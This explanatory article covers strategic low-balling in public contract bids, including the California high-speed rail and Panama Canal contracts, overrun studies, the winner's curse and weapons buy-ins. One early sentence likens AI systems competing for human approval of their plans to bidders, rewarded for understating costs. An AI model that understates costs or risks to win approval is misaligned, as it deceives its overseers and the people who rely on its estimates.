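# Strategic underestimation of costs and risks in competitive contract bids

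## How competitive contracts are awarded, paid and changed

Strategic underestimation, or low-balling, means stating a lower cost, shorter schedule or smaller risk than the bidder expects, in order to win a contract. It is a common complaint about public contracts, in weapons buying as much as in roads and railways, because the buyer must choose a bid years before anyone knows what the work will cost. A firm that bids low is more likely to win, and it can later try to recover the difference or leave the buyer to bear it.

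In 2013 the California High-Speed Rail Authority, the state agency behind a planned bullet train between San Francisco and Los Angeles, chose a builder for the first 29 miles, from Madera to Fresno. A joint venture led by the contractor Tutor Perini beat four other teams with a bid of $985.1 million. The bid had the lowest price and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bullet train bid rules altered*, the lowest technical score. By the end of February 2026 the contract amount was $4.07 billion after 717 amendments, according to the authority's *Contracts Expenditures Report* (2026), and work was still going on.

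When AI systems compete to have a human approve their plans, an approver who favours the plan that appears to cost least rewards them for understating costs, much as a tender decided mainly on price rewards contractors for doing so.

The California figures may reflect a deliberately low bid that proved profitable. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that critics had accused Tutor Perini of bidding low and then seeking amendments, though it added that the firm had handled many major projects successfully. But a price can also quadruple because the bidder made an honest mistake or because the buyer ended up ordering different work. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how such contracts work.

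### From specification to final payment

In a tender, the buyer first writes a specification of what it wants. Firms then submit sealed bids, which are priced offers they prepare without seeing each other's. The buyer awards the contract under a rule it announced beforehand. After work starts, the parties amend the contract as problems come up, and the buyer makes a final payment once they have settled the value of the amendments.

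The award rule determines how much a bidder gains by cutting its price. California scored its bids 70 percent on price and 30 percent on technical merit, according to the trade magazine ENR. The agency's board had first adopted a two-step process in which evaluators would rank the five teams on technical merit alone, drop the bottom two, and open only the remaining three price envelopes. That process would have eliminated Tutor Perini's team in the first step, the Los Angeles Times reported. The agency changed the procedure in July 2012, and a spokesman said the change could save the state hundreds of millions of dollars. The board approved the winning bid 6-0, as Williams (2013) reported for the Associated Press.

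Buyers check low bids before they sign. When the Panama Canal Authority bought a new set of locks in 2009, one board scored the technical proposals and a second board, staffed by different employees, verified that the prices met the authority's requirements. A contracting officer then had to confirm the winner's qualifications, as the authority's *Panama Canal Announces Best Value Proposal for New Set of Locks* explains. After the award, the competing groups had five days to review the decision and three more to protest, and the authority expected work to begin within 42 days, according to its *After Thorough Review, ACP Confirms “Best Value” Proposal Wins Expansion’s Largest Contract*. The winner, a consortium led by the Spanish firm Sacyr, bid $3.12 billion against rival bids of $4.18 billion and $5.98 billion. It also had the highest technical score of the three, according to FreightWaves'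 *Panama Canal Authority opens bids*, so a very low price does not necessarily mean a weak proposal.

None of this prevented a long dispute over payment, which was still going on about nine years after the locks opened in 2016. In October 2025 a tribunal rejected a claim by Sacyr for up to €1.7 billion in cost overruns, and TodoAlicante (2025) reported that the company would pursue the matter in a separate arbitration in Miami.

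### Why the contract leaves gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties will do, and who will pay, in every situation that might come up. All large construction and weapons contracts are incomplete, because nobody knows exactly what lies under the ground or what a regulator will demand in three years.

A buyer may also leave a specification incomplete by choice. It can usually make the specification more complete by spending more on design before asking for bids, but it may reasonably decide not to. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) model this choice in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*. The buyer either pays for a comprehensive design up front or pays for renegotiation later. In their model, fixed-price contracts perform worse as projects become more complex, because the parties spend too much on renegotiating them.

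California's high-speed rail agency had completed only about 15 percent of the design for the first segment when it sought bids. It was also short of land and of agreements with utility companies, and it signed the contract the same day a court ruling effectively froze the bond money it needed to buy property. The California State Auditor's *California High-Speed Rail Authority* (2018) attributes the agency's hurry to a $2.6 billion federal grant that originally required completion by 2017.

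Gaps in a contract are filled by change orders, which are amendments that add or alter work after award and set its price. Either side can start one. Some contracts also specify in advance a type of unexpected condition that will be paid for, leaving only the amount to be settled. For example, the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *California High-Speed Rail Change Orders* (2025) lists a $522,000 payment to Tutor Perini's team under a "Differing Site Conditions" clause, which covers ground or structures that differ materially from what the contract assumed.

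The buyer caused most of the changes in California, at least early on. By mid-2018 the agency had approved more than $600 million of change orders on its three active construction contracts, and the California State Auditor classed 78 percent of them as directed by the agency. Late land purchases alone added $64 million and 17 months to the Madera–Fresno contract. On the same contract, the agency had set aside $69 million to pay utility companies to move their own lines, but it then gave the work to the contractor and by 2017 expected that work to cost $216 million. Some changes expanded the railway, such as a $153 million order that extended one project by 2.7 miles to reach an Amtrak station.

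This evidence weakens the explanation that the bidder hid the true cost, but does not rule it out. The audit stops in 2018, and most of the growth in the Madera–Fresno contract came later. An experienced contractor can also predict change orders when the specification lacks detail and the buyer does not yet own the land. Although the buyer formally requests these changes, the bidder may have counted on them when it chose its price.

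### Lock-in

Before awarding a contract, the buyer can make several firms compete on price. Once it has chosen a contractor and work has begun, it loses those alternatives, which is called lock-in. Because of lock-in, the contractor can price a change order without competing against other firms, as it had to when it bid.

Suppose the buyer discovers that it needs an extra bridge, which the contractor on site can build for 10. If the original specification had included the bridge, competition would have pushed its price down towards 10. Bringing in another firm now would mean a new tender, months of delay and two crews on one site, adding 15 to the cost and bringing the total to 25. The buyer is therefore better off accepting any price below 25 from the contractor on site. The price they agree between 10 and 25 depends on bargaining skill, how badly the buyer needs the work finished, and whether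 the buyer has any idea that the true cost is 10.

Tutor Perini's team asked a California agency for more than $21 million for unanticipated bridge construction. The firm that the agency had hired to oversee the contract estimated $7.4 million, but the agency paid $18.6 million. The California State Auditor found no documentation to justify the higher figure. An agency director said the agency had at first expected the contractor to absorb some of the work, so part of the gap may reflect a dispute over who should pay rather than over what the bridge cost. In four of the eleven change orders examined in this part of the audit, the agency either paid more than its overseer recommended or paid for work that the overseer had initially judged to be in the contract already. The sample is small, covering $38 million out of more than $600 million.

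Deadlines make lock-in worse. Missing the federal completion date, by then extended to December 2022, could have exposed the state to repaying up to $3.5 billion, and a buyer facing that risk cannot easily threaten to switch contractors. The contract for the neighbouring stretch of line was originally priced at $1.365 billion and now stands at $3.81 billion. The agency's staff spent several months negotiating disputed change orders with the incumbent joint venture, with the focus on finishing the guideway by the end of 2026, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority (2026).

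### Three ways to pay

How much an overrun hurts the contractor depends on the payment terms. Under a fixed-price contract the buyer pays an agreed sum and the contractor bears any overrun on the agreed work. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. A target-cost contract sits between them: the parties agree on a target and split whatever difference emerges. One formula covers all three:

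**price = target cost + fee + buyer's share of the overrun**

Here the overrun is the outturn cost (what the work cost in the end) minus the target cost. The buyer pays none of the overrun under a fixed-price contract and all of it under a cost-plus contract. If the target cost is 100, the fee is 10 and the outturn cost is 130, the overrun is 30.

| Contract | Buyer's share of the overrun | Buyer pays | Contractor's result |
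|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | 0 | 110 | −20 |
| Target-cost, equal sharing | 15 | 125 | −5 |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee | 30 | 140 | +10 |

The contractor's profit or loss is the price minus 130. Each unit of cost the contractor saves is worth 1 to it under the fixed price, 0.5 under equal sharing and nothing under cost-plus, which is the usual argument for fixed prices.

The formula also shows how much a bidder loses by understating its target. Suppose the bidder states a target of 90 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged. Under the fixed price it receives 100 and loses 30, which is 10 worse than before. Under equal sharing it receives 120 and loses 10, which is 5 worse. Under cost-plus it still receives 140, so a buyer who awards a cost-plus contract by comparing targets is relying on figures that bidders can understate without reducing this payment.

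Buyers still use cost-plus contracts mainly because somebody has to carry the risk, and contractors charge for carrying it. Euske and Wang (2012), in *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement*, write that the United States turned to cost-plus for weapons after the Second World War, especially in early development, because nobody could reliably estimate the cost of such complex systems in advance. France did the same, then returned to fixed prices in the late 1980s after large overruns. Euske and Wang cite earlier research that put French overruns at 5 to 10 percent, against an American average of 26 percent. They warn against crediting the contract type for this difference, because the French state controlled most of its arms industry and employed engineers who could judge a contractor's figures. Without that knowledge, they argue, a fixed price encourages the contractor to add a risk premium,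 and also to pad its estimate if it has no rival to undercut it.

A fixed price holds only while the work stays the same, and the parties can and often do modify such contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2014). Its example is the Expeditionary Combat Support System, a cancelled Air Force system whose fixed-price terms had become virtually indistinguishable from cost-plus. If the buyer in the worked example adds a change order priced at 30 for extra work that costs the contractor 5, the price of the original work stays at 110, but the total price rises to 140 and the outturn cost to 135. The contractor's loss of 20 becomes a profit of 5.

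The bidder's choice fits in one line: a lower bid raises the chance of winning and lowers the payment, unless the bidder can raise the payment later. A firm that expects to spend 100 on the specified work, and to clear 25 on change orders, can bid 85 and still finish 10 ahead. An equally efficient rival that expects no such gain, and wants the same profit, has to bid 110 and will lose. (Bidding below expected cost in this way has a name in the weapons business, "buying in".)

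Bidders do seem to anticipate changes to the contract, but this can raise their prices as well as lower them. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway paving contracts and found that bidders respond strategically to gaps in the contract. They also found that adaptation costs, the expense of disruption and haggling when plans change, accounted for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) likewise describe contractors in Texas adjusting their bids to cover renegotiation and the reordering of tasks. The buyer therefore pays part of these costs in advance, through the bid price. Paving is routine work, so these percentages can't safely be applied to a bullet train or a fighter aircraft.

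### A bid is not an approval estimate

Much of the literature on cost overruns concerns the estimate that a project's promoter, often a government agency, publishes to get the project approved or funded, rather than contractors' bids. Promoters also compete, for public money and votes, and have their own reasons to state a low figure. But unlike a winning bidder, a promoter doesn't sign a contract to deliver at its estimate. It also makes the estimate earlier, and the estimate covers much more than one contractor's share of the work.

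The California railway has both a promoters' estimate for the whole system and a contractor's price for part of it. Its promoters told voters in 2008 that it would cost $33 billion, and the estimate has since reached about $126 billion, according to Construction Owners' *California High-Speed Rail Project Cost Climbs to $126B Amid Delays, Funding Gap*. That growth is not direct evidence of whether Tutor Perini's team understated its price for 29 miles of civil works. Promoters can also change the project after estimating its cost. The system estimate rose 81 percent between 2009 and 2018, and the California State Auditor calculated that it would have risen 111 percent if the agency had not decided to share existing tracks on parts of the route.

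Even for a single contract, measured cost growth depends on the baseline. The Los Angeles Times' *Tutor Perini/Zachry/Parsons leads on bullet train contract* (2013) reported that, before the bids came in, the agency had expected the Madera–Fresno work to cost between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. Today's contract amount is 313 percent above the winning bid and 126 percent above the top of that range. The team with the best technical score bid about $1.4 billion. If that was an honest price for the work as specified, low-balling could explain a few hundred million dollars of the growth, and the other $2.5 billion or more must have another cause.

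Press coverage regularly mixes overruns measured from the winning bid with overruns measured from a forecast. During the Panama dispute, the Lincoln Daily News (2014) compared a 50 percent increase over the winning consortium's bid with a 2003 study from Aalborg University in Denmark, which found that 258 transport projects had cost an average of 28 percent more than forecast. Panama's overrun looks almost twice the average in this comparison because it is measured from an unusually low bid. The same total cost is about 34 percent above the canal authority's own target price of $3.48 billion.

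## How far costs are understated, and how much of it is deliberate

The Aalborg study cited during the Panama dispute is the best-known measurement of cost overruns. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared actual construction costs with those estimated at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. It covered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects.

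| Type of project | Number | Average overrun on the decision-to-build estimate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual projects scatter around the average. For bridges and tunnels it is almost twice the average of 33.8 percent, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular tunnel will cost.

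The study also tested whether estimates improved over time and found no significant trend, either among the 111 projects with a known decision year or among the 246 with a known completion year. It concludes that estimates were as bad at the end of the period as 70 years earlier. That is a little strong, because a modest improvement could easily go undetected in 111 projects that vary this much.

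These overruns are measured against promoters' estimates, not contractors' bids, so a railway can overrun by 45 percent even if every contractor bid honestly. The study still matters for bidding because it argues from the pattern of overruns that promoters lied, and a critic of contractors could make the same argument about low bids.

### From the pattern to lying

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue by ruling out other explanations, starting with technical ones such as bad data, crude methods and honest mistakes. They say such errors should make about as many estimates too high as too low. But they found so many more underestimates than overestimates that chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in a thousand samples. They add that crude methods should improve with practice, but they saw no sign of improvement.

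A planner who sincerely expects a project to go well may underestimate its costs without lying. "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" accepts that such optimism would make estimates too low more often than too high. But it rejects optimism as the main cause, on the grounds that a whole profession is unlikely to have stayed optimistic for 70 years while its forecasts kept failing.

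The remaining explanation is self-interest. A low estimate makes approval more likely, the people who gain from approval can influence the estimate, and the penalties for being wrong are small. On this view, forecasters learned from experience that underestimating works in their favor. Some planners defend the practice as a public service because contractors would spend a more generous budget. The authors reply that a project that falsely looks cheap can displace a better one, which wastes more money than underestimating saves.

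Flyvbjerg and colleagues support the charge of intent with interviews that Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, conducted with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. Interviewees repeatedly told Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One planner admitted lowering the costs and raising the passenger numbers several times for a local politician. This is much better evidence of deliberate understatement than any average overrun, but it comes from a small number of projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also disclaim "final proof", although their abstract says that error cannot explain the underestimation.

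The argument by elimination doesn't rule out honest error. Even if honest errors average zero across all proposed projects, they need not average zero across the projects that governments choose to build, because a project with an underestimated cost looks cheaper and is more likely to be chosen. The case against optimism is also weaker than it looks, because planners learn slowly from experience. A planner who estimates the cost of a tunnel may wait 15 years for the final account, and may have changed jobs twice by then.

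### The dispute of 2018

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, attacked this work in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), accusing Flyvbjerg and his co-authors of spreading myths and cherry-picking data. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) and accused their critics of statistical ineptitude.

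Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contract award. They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overrun, because designs are still rough then and projects legitimately change. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the right baseline depends on the question. They want to know whether decision makers had good information when they approved a project, and an estimate made after approval can't have informed that decision. They agree that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, so their average overruns, which are measured from the decision to build, can't be used to show that bidders understated costs.

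The critics objected that the sample of 258 projects was not representative of transport projects in general, that a representative sample would have needed 383, and that larger studies already existed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the 2002 paper had already called its sample probably unrepresentative and argued that true overruns were probably larger, since managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their accounts. The larger studies the critics cited were five on highways in individual US states. Three appeared too late to be considered in the 2002 paper, and one of the other two used 106 projects, not 817 as the critics claimed. The average project cost in these studies ranged from about $1 million to about $5 million, compared with $349 million in the 2002 sample, and all five studies measured overruns from the contract budget.

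Later collections by the same group, of 806 and then 2,062 projects, gave similar results. This is a good answer to the criticism that the sample was too small, but a larger sample can still be unrepresentative if projects are included because their data happen to be available. Outsiders also can't easily check the data, because many sources supplied it only under non-disclosure agreements.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the nine-in-ten figure for cost overruns a canard. They cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian projects finish close to their announced cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the institute assumed no early overrun for the 68 percent of projects that lacked early cost data, and dropped 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset as outliers. Among the 51 projects whose figures the institute collected by hand, 65 percent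 ran over, by an average of 52 percent.

They also cite Love's earlier work against him. In a sample of 58 Australian transport projects that he and others published in 2012, 55 cost more than the budget at contract award. This figure comes closest of any in the exchange to measuring overruns relative to bids, although it presumably includes payments for work the buyers added later.

The critics said that the question in the 2002 paper's title, "Error or Lie?", offers a false choice, and that costs grow mostly because scope changes and complex projects run into trouble. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they have never treated the two as exclusive, because self-deception and deception can both affect the same project. They agree that scope changes raise costs, but say planners know that these changes happen and keep allowing too little for them. They also quote a planner interviewed for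 a study published in 2004, who said of his trade, "You know that the budget is too low".

The group had changed its position on this last point since 2002. In the original paper it rejected optimism as a primary cause, but in the reply it calls "human bias, psychological and political" the root of the problem. This is a large concession on how much of the overrun is deliberate, because psychological bias is not deliberate. In the reply the group also repeats its claim that honest errors would be close to random, which overlooks the effect of choosing the projects that look cheapest.

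### Sweden and the Pentagon

More recent Swedish data show how much depends on when the estimate was made. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, examined all 276 national road and rail projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022. Their final costs averaged only 4 percent more than the estimate at the government's final go-ahead, and the median overrun was 1 percent. Before the go-ahead things look very different. In a second, partly overlapping set of projects, the estimated cost rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first entry in the national plan and the point where it was ready for construction. (Eliasson works at the Swedish Transport Administration, which makes these estimates, as well as at Linköping University. He also adjusts costs with a construction index that has risen faster than general inflation, so the real increases were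 larger.)

Sweden can cancel a project at several points between its start and the formal decision, but almost never does. The effective decision is therefore made at the start, when the estimate is least accurate. Swedish overruns are trivial when measured from the formal decision, but they exceed the Aalborg average for railways when measured from the effective one.

Costs rose by 60 percent on average, but by 20 percent or less in half of the projects and enormously in a minority. Eliasson suspects that early estimates tend to reflect a project's most likely cost, which is lower than its average cost when a few projects go badly wrong. Suppose that of ten similar projects, four cost 100, three cost 120, two cost 150 and one costs 400. An estimator who honestly states the most likely cost will say 100 every time. Six of the projects will then overrun, and the average overrun across all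 ten will be 46 percent.

Stating the most likely cost can mislead a buyer who takes it for an average. In 1987 the directors of Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the forecast a best possible outcome and treat the case as deception, but we can't tell from the numbers alone what the directors believed.

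Eliasson doubts that the Swedish agency lies, because its total budget does not depend on the estimate for any single project. Local backers of a project have more reason to distort the figures, and the government sometimes orders a project into the plan before anyone has properly assessed it. He also describes how costs can rise even if nobody understated them at the start. For example, once everybody knows that a project will go ahead, a municipality whose consent it needs can demand expensive additions in return.

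The standard source on American weapons is GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, on which the department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The average time major programmes take to deliver a first capability has grown to over 12 years. GAO attributes this to overly optimistic schedules and expects the average to rise further, because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates. The managers of those programmes can presumably already see that they will deliver later than scheduled.

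Some cost increases are very large. By 2025 the estimated cost of Sentinel, a nuclear missile programme, was $129 billion, nearly $35 billion (more than a third) above the first estimate, and the F-35 fighter went $250 billion over its original plan, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO picked these cases as examples of waste, so they are weak evidence about the average programme. Both increases are also measured from the government's plan for a whole programme, not from a contractor's bid. In its 2025 assessment, GAO attributed recent cost growth to development delays and inflation, among other causes, and a contractor who fails to foresee inflation has not deliberately underbid.

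### The winner's curse

A buyer who takes the lowest bid tends to pick a bidder who has underestimated the cost, even if every bidder is honest. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a simple model shows how large it can be.

Suppose that n firms compete for a job that would cost any of them the same amount, c. None of them knows c. Each firm makes an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between c − a and c + a, so the estimates are right on average. The lowest of the n estimates then averages

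**c − a(n − 1)/(n + 1)**

The estimates can be treated as n points scattered along a line of length 2a. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, 2a/(n + 1). The lowest estimate lies one piece above the bottom of the line, so its average position is c − a + 2a/(n + 1), which simplifies to the formula.

If the true cost is 100 and estimates can miss by up to 20 either way, the results are as follows.

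| Bidders | Average lowest estimate | Winner's average loss if it bids its estimate | Chance that the lowest estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 75% |
| 5 | 86.7 | 13.3 | 97% |
| 10 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 99.9% |

With ten bidders, the job almost always costs more than the winning bid, and by a wide margin. No bidder has deliberately understated its costs, but the pattern looks like systematic low-balling to the buyer.

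A careful bidder can correct for this by asking what the job is likely to cost if its own estimate is the lowest, because only then will it have to do the work. For example, a firm that estimates 90 and faces four rivals should expect a cost of 103.3 if it wins, because the lowest of five estimates is 13.3 too low on average. If it bids less than 103.3, it will lose money on average. The correction grows with the number of rivals, but so does the pressure on a firm to cut its price.

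A firm can do better than break even, however. If all the firms reason this way and have no other information about the cost, no firm can do better than adding the full 20 to its estimate. The firm that estimates 90 then bids 110, the highest cost its estimate allows. The winning bid averages 106.7 with five bidders and 103.6 with ten, so the buyer still gains from extra competition. The job costs less than the winning bid on average, which leaves the winner a modest profit. So if all bidders were this careful, honest error would not produce overruns relative to the winning bid.

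Many people are not this careful in laboratory experiments. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) studied the reverse of a tender, in which the highest bidder buys an object of unknown value and can easily pay too much. Subjects who had already taken part in earlier auctions made money on average in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively, when the theory recommends bidding less aggressively, and lost money.

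In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (1989), Dyer, Kagel and Levin had construction executives bid to supply an item of uncertain cost, with the lowest bid winning. Despite their experience in the trade, the executives bid too low and lost money, much as students did.

In *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, Dyer and Kagel (1996) later examined how construction firms survive in practice. They argue that firms survive partly because contractors rely on knowledge of particular kinds of job, which was useless in the laboratory, and partly because a low bidder who discovers an arithmetic mistake can often withdraw without penalty. Real firms also differ in their costs, so the lowest bidder is sometimes the firm with the lowest costs. The experiments make honest underbidding plausible even among professionals, but they don't measure how much of it happens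 on real contracts.

### Choosing among projects has the same effect

A government that picks projects from a long list is in much the same position as a buyer comparing bids. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved that if forecasts are right on average across all candidate projects, and a more favourable forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, then the chosen projects will do worse than forecast on average. This holds even if the forecast is only one influence on the decision. A stricter standard for approval makes the average gap larger, although the chosen projects are still better than projects picked at random. Eliasson and Fosgerau raised this objection to Flyvbjerg's argument five years before the dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui.

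They then tested whether the effect could be large enough to matter. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021, and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. A computer added random errors that averaged zero and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects overran by an average of about 15 percent when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by around 30 percent when it was 50 percent. In a survey of 21 studies of real projects, average overruns ranged from 0 to 50 percent, so selection alone could account for many of them.

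How much project selection contributes to cost overruns depends on how inaccurate the early forecasts are, which Eliasson and Fosgerau could not measure because they had no outcomes for rejected projects. They say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

In the bidding model, a little selection is enough to match the Aalborg results. If a government chooses the cheapest-looking of three equally good projects, each with a true cost of 100 and an honest estimate somewhere between 60 and 140, the chosen project will overrun 87.5 percent of the time, and the average overrun will be 29 percent. The Aalborg figures were 86 and 28 percent. The close match is partly a coincidence, because real projects differ in merit, which weakens the effect. But it means we can't tell from the two headline figures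 whether estimators lie or are honest but estimate poorly.

Other patterns in the data are just as ambiguous. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that roads overrun less than railways because American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while rail projects must win votes or grants, which gives their promoters a reason to lie. But stronger competition also strengthens the selection effect, so honest estimates could produce the same difference. In the Swedish data, costs rise sharply after the stage at which projects compete for a place in the plan, and hardly at all after the go-ahead, when few projects are still at risk. Selection could explain this pattern, but so could promoters understating costs until their project was safe. Eliasson considers it uncontroversial that political and psychological biases exist, but unclear how much they contribute.

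### What could tell intent from selection

Losing bids provide useful information that an overrun figure omits. If bidders make honest errors, their bids should scatter around the true cost, and the average bid should be a much better forecast than the lowest. The three bids for the Panama locks averaged $4.43 billion, and the winning bid was $3.12 billion. The 50 percent overrun reported in 2014 would have brought the cost to about $4.7 billion. The winner may therefore just have had the lowest of three widely scattered honest estimates. But three bids are very few, and a firm that deliberately underbid two honest rivals could have produced the same numbers. The size of the overrun is therefore weak evidence of deliberate underbidding, though the bids don't rule it out.

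If the bids had all been close together and the same work had then cost 50 percent more than any of them, selecting the lowest bid could not explain the overrun, because that bid would have been close to the average. Either all the bidders missed the same problem, or they all expected to be paid extra later.

A more direct test is whether bids change with the chance of recovering a loss. An honest estimate of a bridge's cost should be the same whether or not the contract makes change orders easy to obtain. If a firm bids lower when they are easy, it is probably counting on them. A fair comparison is difficult because a vague specification both invites change orders and makes the cost harder to estimate, which worsens the winner's curse. A researcher would need tenders that differ in the chance of recovery but have similar numbers of bidders and spreads of bids. The prices within a single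 bid can also show that a firm is underbidding deliberately, if it charges more specifically for the items it expects the buyer to need in larger quantities than the tender states.

The best evidence of intent would be the bidder's internal estimate, which buyers and researchers rarely see. If a firm's own estimators put a job at 110 and the firm bid 90, the low bid was not an honest error. If they put it at 90, the firm probably believed its price, unless its managers had pressured the estimators as the politician pressured the planner in Wachs's interviews. Even a gap between 110 and 90 doesn't show why the firm bid low. It may have accepted a loss of 20 to keep its crews employed through a slack year, or it may have planned to recover the money.

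## Buying in and getting well in weapons contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026), part of the rulebook for US federal purchasing, defines buying in as bidding below expected cost while expecting to recover the loss in one of two ways. The firm may increase the contract amount after award, for example through unnecessary or overpriced change orders, or receive follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. Recovering the loss is known in the trade as "getting well".

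A road builder has little more to sell to the same buyer once the road is finished, so it has to recover the loss on a low bid mostly through change orders. A weapons firm can also count on follow-on work, which is usually much larger than the original contract. Production and support generally make up 90 percent of a programme's total cost, according to *What causes buy-ins on production?*, a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk. The post assumes that they also bring in 90 percent of the profit, which doesn't follow, but even a much smaller share could cover a loss on development.

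### One competition, then twenty years of orders

*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes the way most American military aircraft, ships, missiles and combat vehicles are bought as a competition for a franchise. Typically two firms compete for a development contract. The winner produces the detailed design, the tooling and a few units for testing. The Pentagon then buys the weapon in annual lots for as long as 20 years, negotiating a new price for each lot or for a few years at a time. Because only the winner has developed the weapon, it usually has no rival for these contracts.

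The production contracts tend to be profitable, even though the Pentagon can inspect the contractor's costs before agreeing a price. Suppose the two sides expect a batch of weapons to cost 100 and agree a fixed price of 110. If the contractor then finds a way to build the batch for 94, it makes a profit of 16 instead of 10. The Pentagon will use the lower cost when it negotiates later prices, but Dominy and colleagues estimate that this typically takes one to two years, and the contractor keeps the extra profit until then. The contractor can repeat this as long as it keeps finding savings.

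In most industries, a firm pays for its own development and recovers the money from sales, so there is no separate development contract to underbid. In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer explained why weapons are different. The closest commercial products of the 1950s they found in development cost were nylon, colour television and the jet airliner, and government money had helped to develop two of the three. Weapons also have only one main buyer, who may cancel, so a firm that tried to pay for development itself would struggle to find investors.

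J. Ronald Fox's *Arming America* (1974), cited by Dominy and colleagues, adds that the government may step in to prevent a bankruptcy when a large defence firm fails to deliver. A firm that expects to be rescued has less to fear from a loss on development. Lockheed, for example, came close to bankruptcy while building the C-5A transport aircraft, and in 1971 the Air Force replaced the fixed-price contract on condition that Lockheed absorb a $200 million loss (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Lu, *Fixed-Price Development Contracts*, 2012).

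Competitions have also become rarer, which makes losing one more serious. The number of American firms able to build fixed-wing combat aircraft fell from eleven in 1960 to three by the late 1990s. After Boeing's team lost the F-35 contract to Lockheed Martin's in October 2001, the Pentagon awarded no other fighter development contract for at least nine years. A firm bidding for such a rare contract may accept a loss on it to stay in the business.

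David Soergel, who testified to Congress on the subject in 1975, blamed buyers for asking competing firms to propose very similar designs for a weapon that nobody had developed yet. The firms then have little to compete on except price, and nobody can say with confidence what the work should cost. Acquisition Talk points out that this also makes it easier for the winner to deny responsibility for an overrun.

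### When a below-cost bid pays

Suppose a firm expects development to cost $1 billion and bids $800 million at a fixed price. If the weapon reaches production, the firm expects follow-on profits worth $400 million today, after discounting for the years it has to wait. If p is the chance of reaching production, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

**400p − 200**

The firm's expected gain is positive when p is greater than one half. At a 70 percent chance the firm gains $80 million on average, and at 40 percent it loses $40 million.

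If production is more than 50 percent likely, the contract is worth having at $800 million, but the firm might still do better with an honest bid. If it bid $1 billion and won, it would get the same follow-on profits without the loss. Suppose the honest bid has a 20 percent chance of winning and the low bid has a 60 percent chance. If production is 75 percent likely, both bids are worth $60 million on average, and the low bid is better only if production is more likely than that. If an honest bid had no chance of winning, the threshold would return to 50 percent.

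The table shows how changing one feature of the original example affects the break-even chance, which is the loss divided by the follow-on profit.

| Situation | Loss on development ($ million) | Follow-on profit today ($ million) | Break-even chance of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Firm clears $80 million on change orders | 120 | 400 | 30% |
| Buyer pays half the overrun | 100 | 400 | 25% |
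| Follow-on profits arrive five years late | 200 | 272 | 73% |
| Firm loses the profit on support work | 200 | 250 | 80% |
| Second supplier builds 40% of the units | 200 | 240 | 83% |
| Second supplier also halves the profit per unit | 200 | 120 | None is high enough |

(The row on delay uses a discount rate of 8 percent a year, and the row on support assumes that support accounts for $150 million of the profit.)

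Under a cost-plus contract the firm has no loss to recover, so any chance of production is enough to make a low bid worthwhile. This is a serious problem for the buyer, because development is also when the buyer has the best reasons to use cost-plus.

### Cancellation, second suppliers and technical data

Cancellation is the main risk to a firm that has bought in. Acquisition Talk overstates the firm's security when it describes production as basically assured unless costs grow five or ten times over. The defence secretary cancelled the VH-71 presidential helicopter in 2009 because of overruns and delays. The Pentagon can also reduce an order, as the Navy did when it cut production of its DDG-1000 destroyer to three ships. In the example, halving the order would halve the follow-on profit to $200 million, and the firm would break even only if production were certain.

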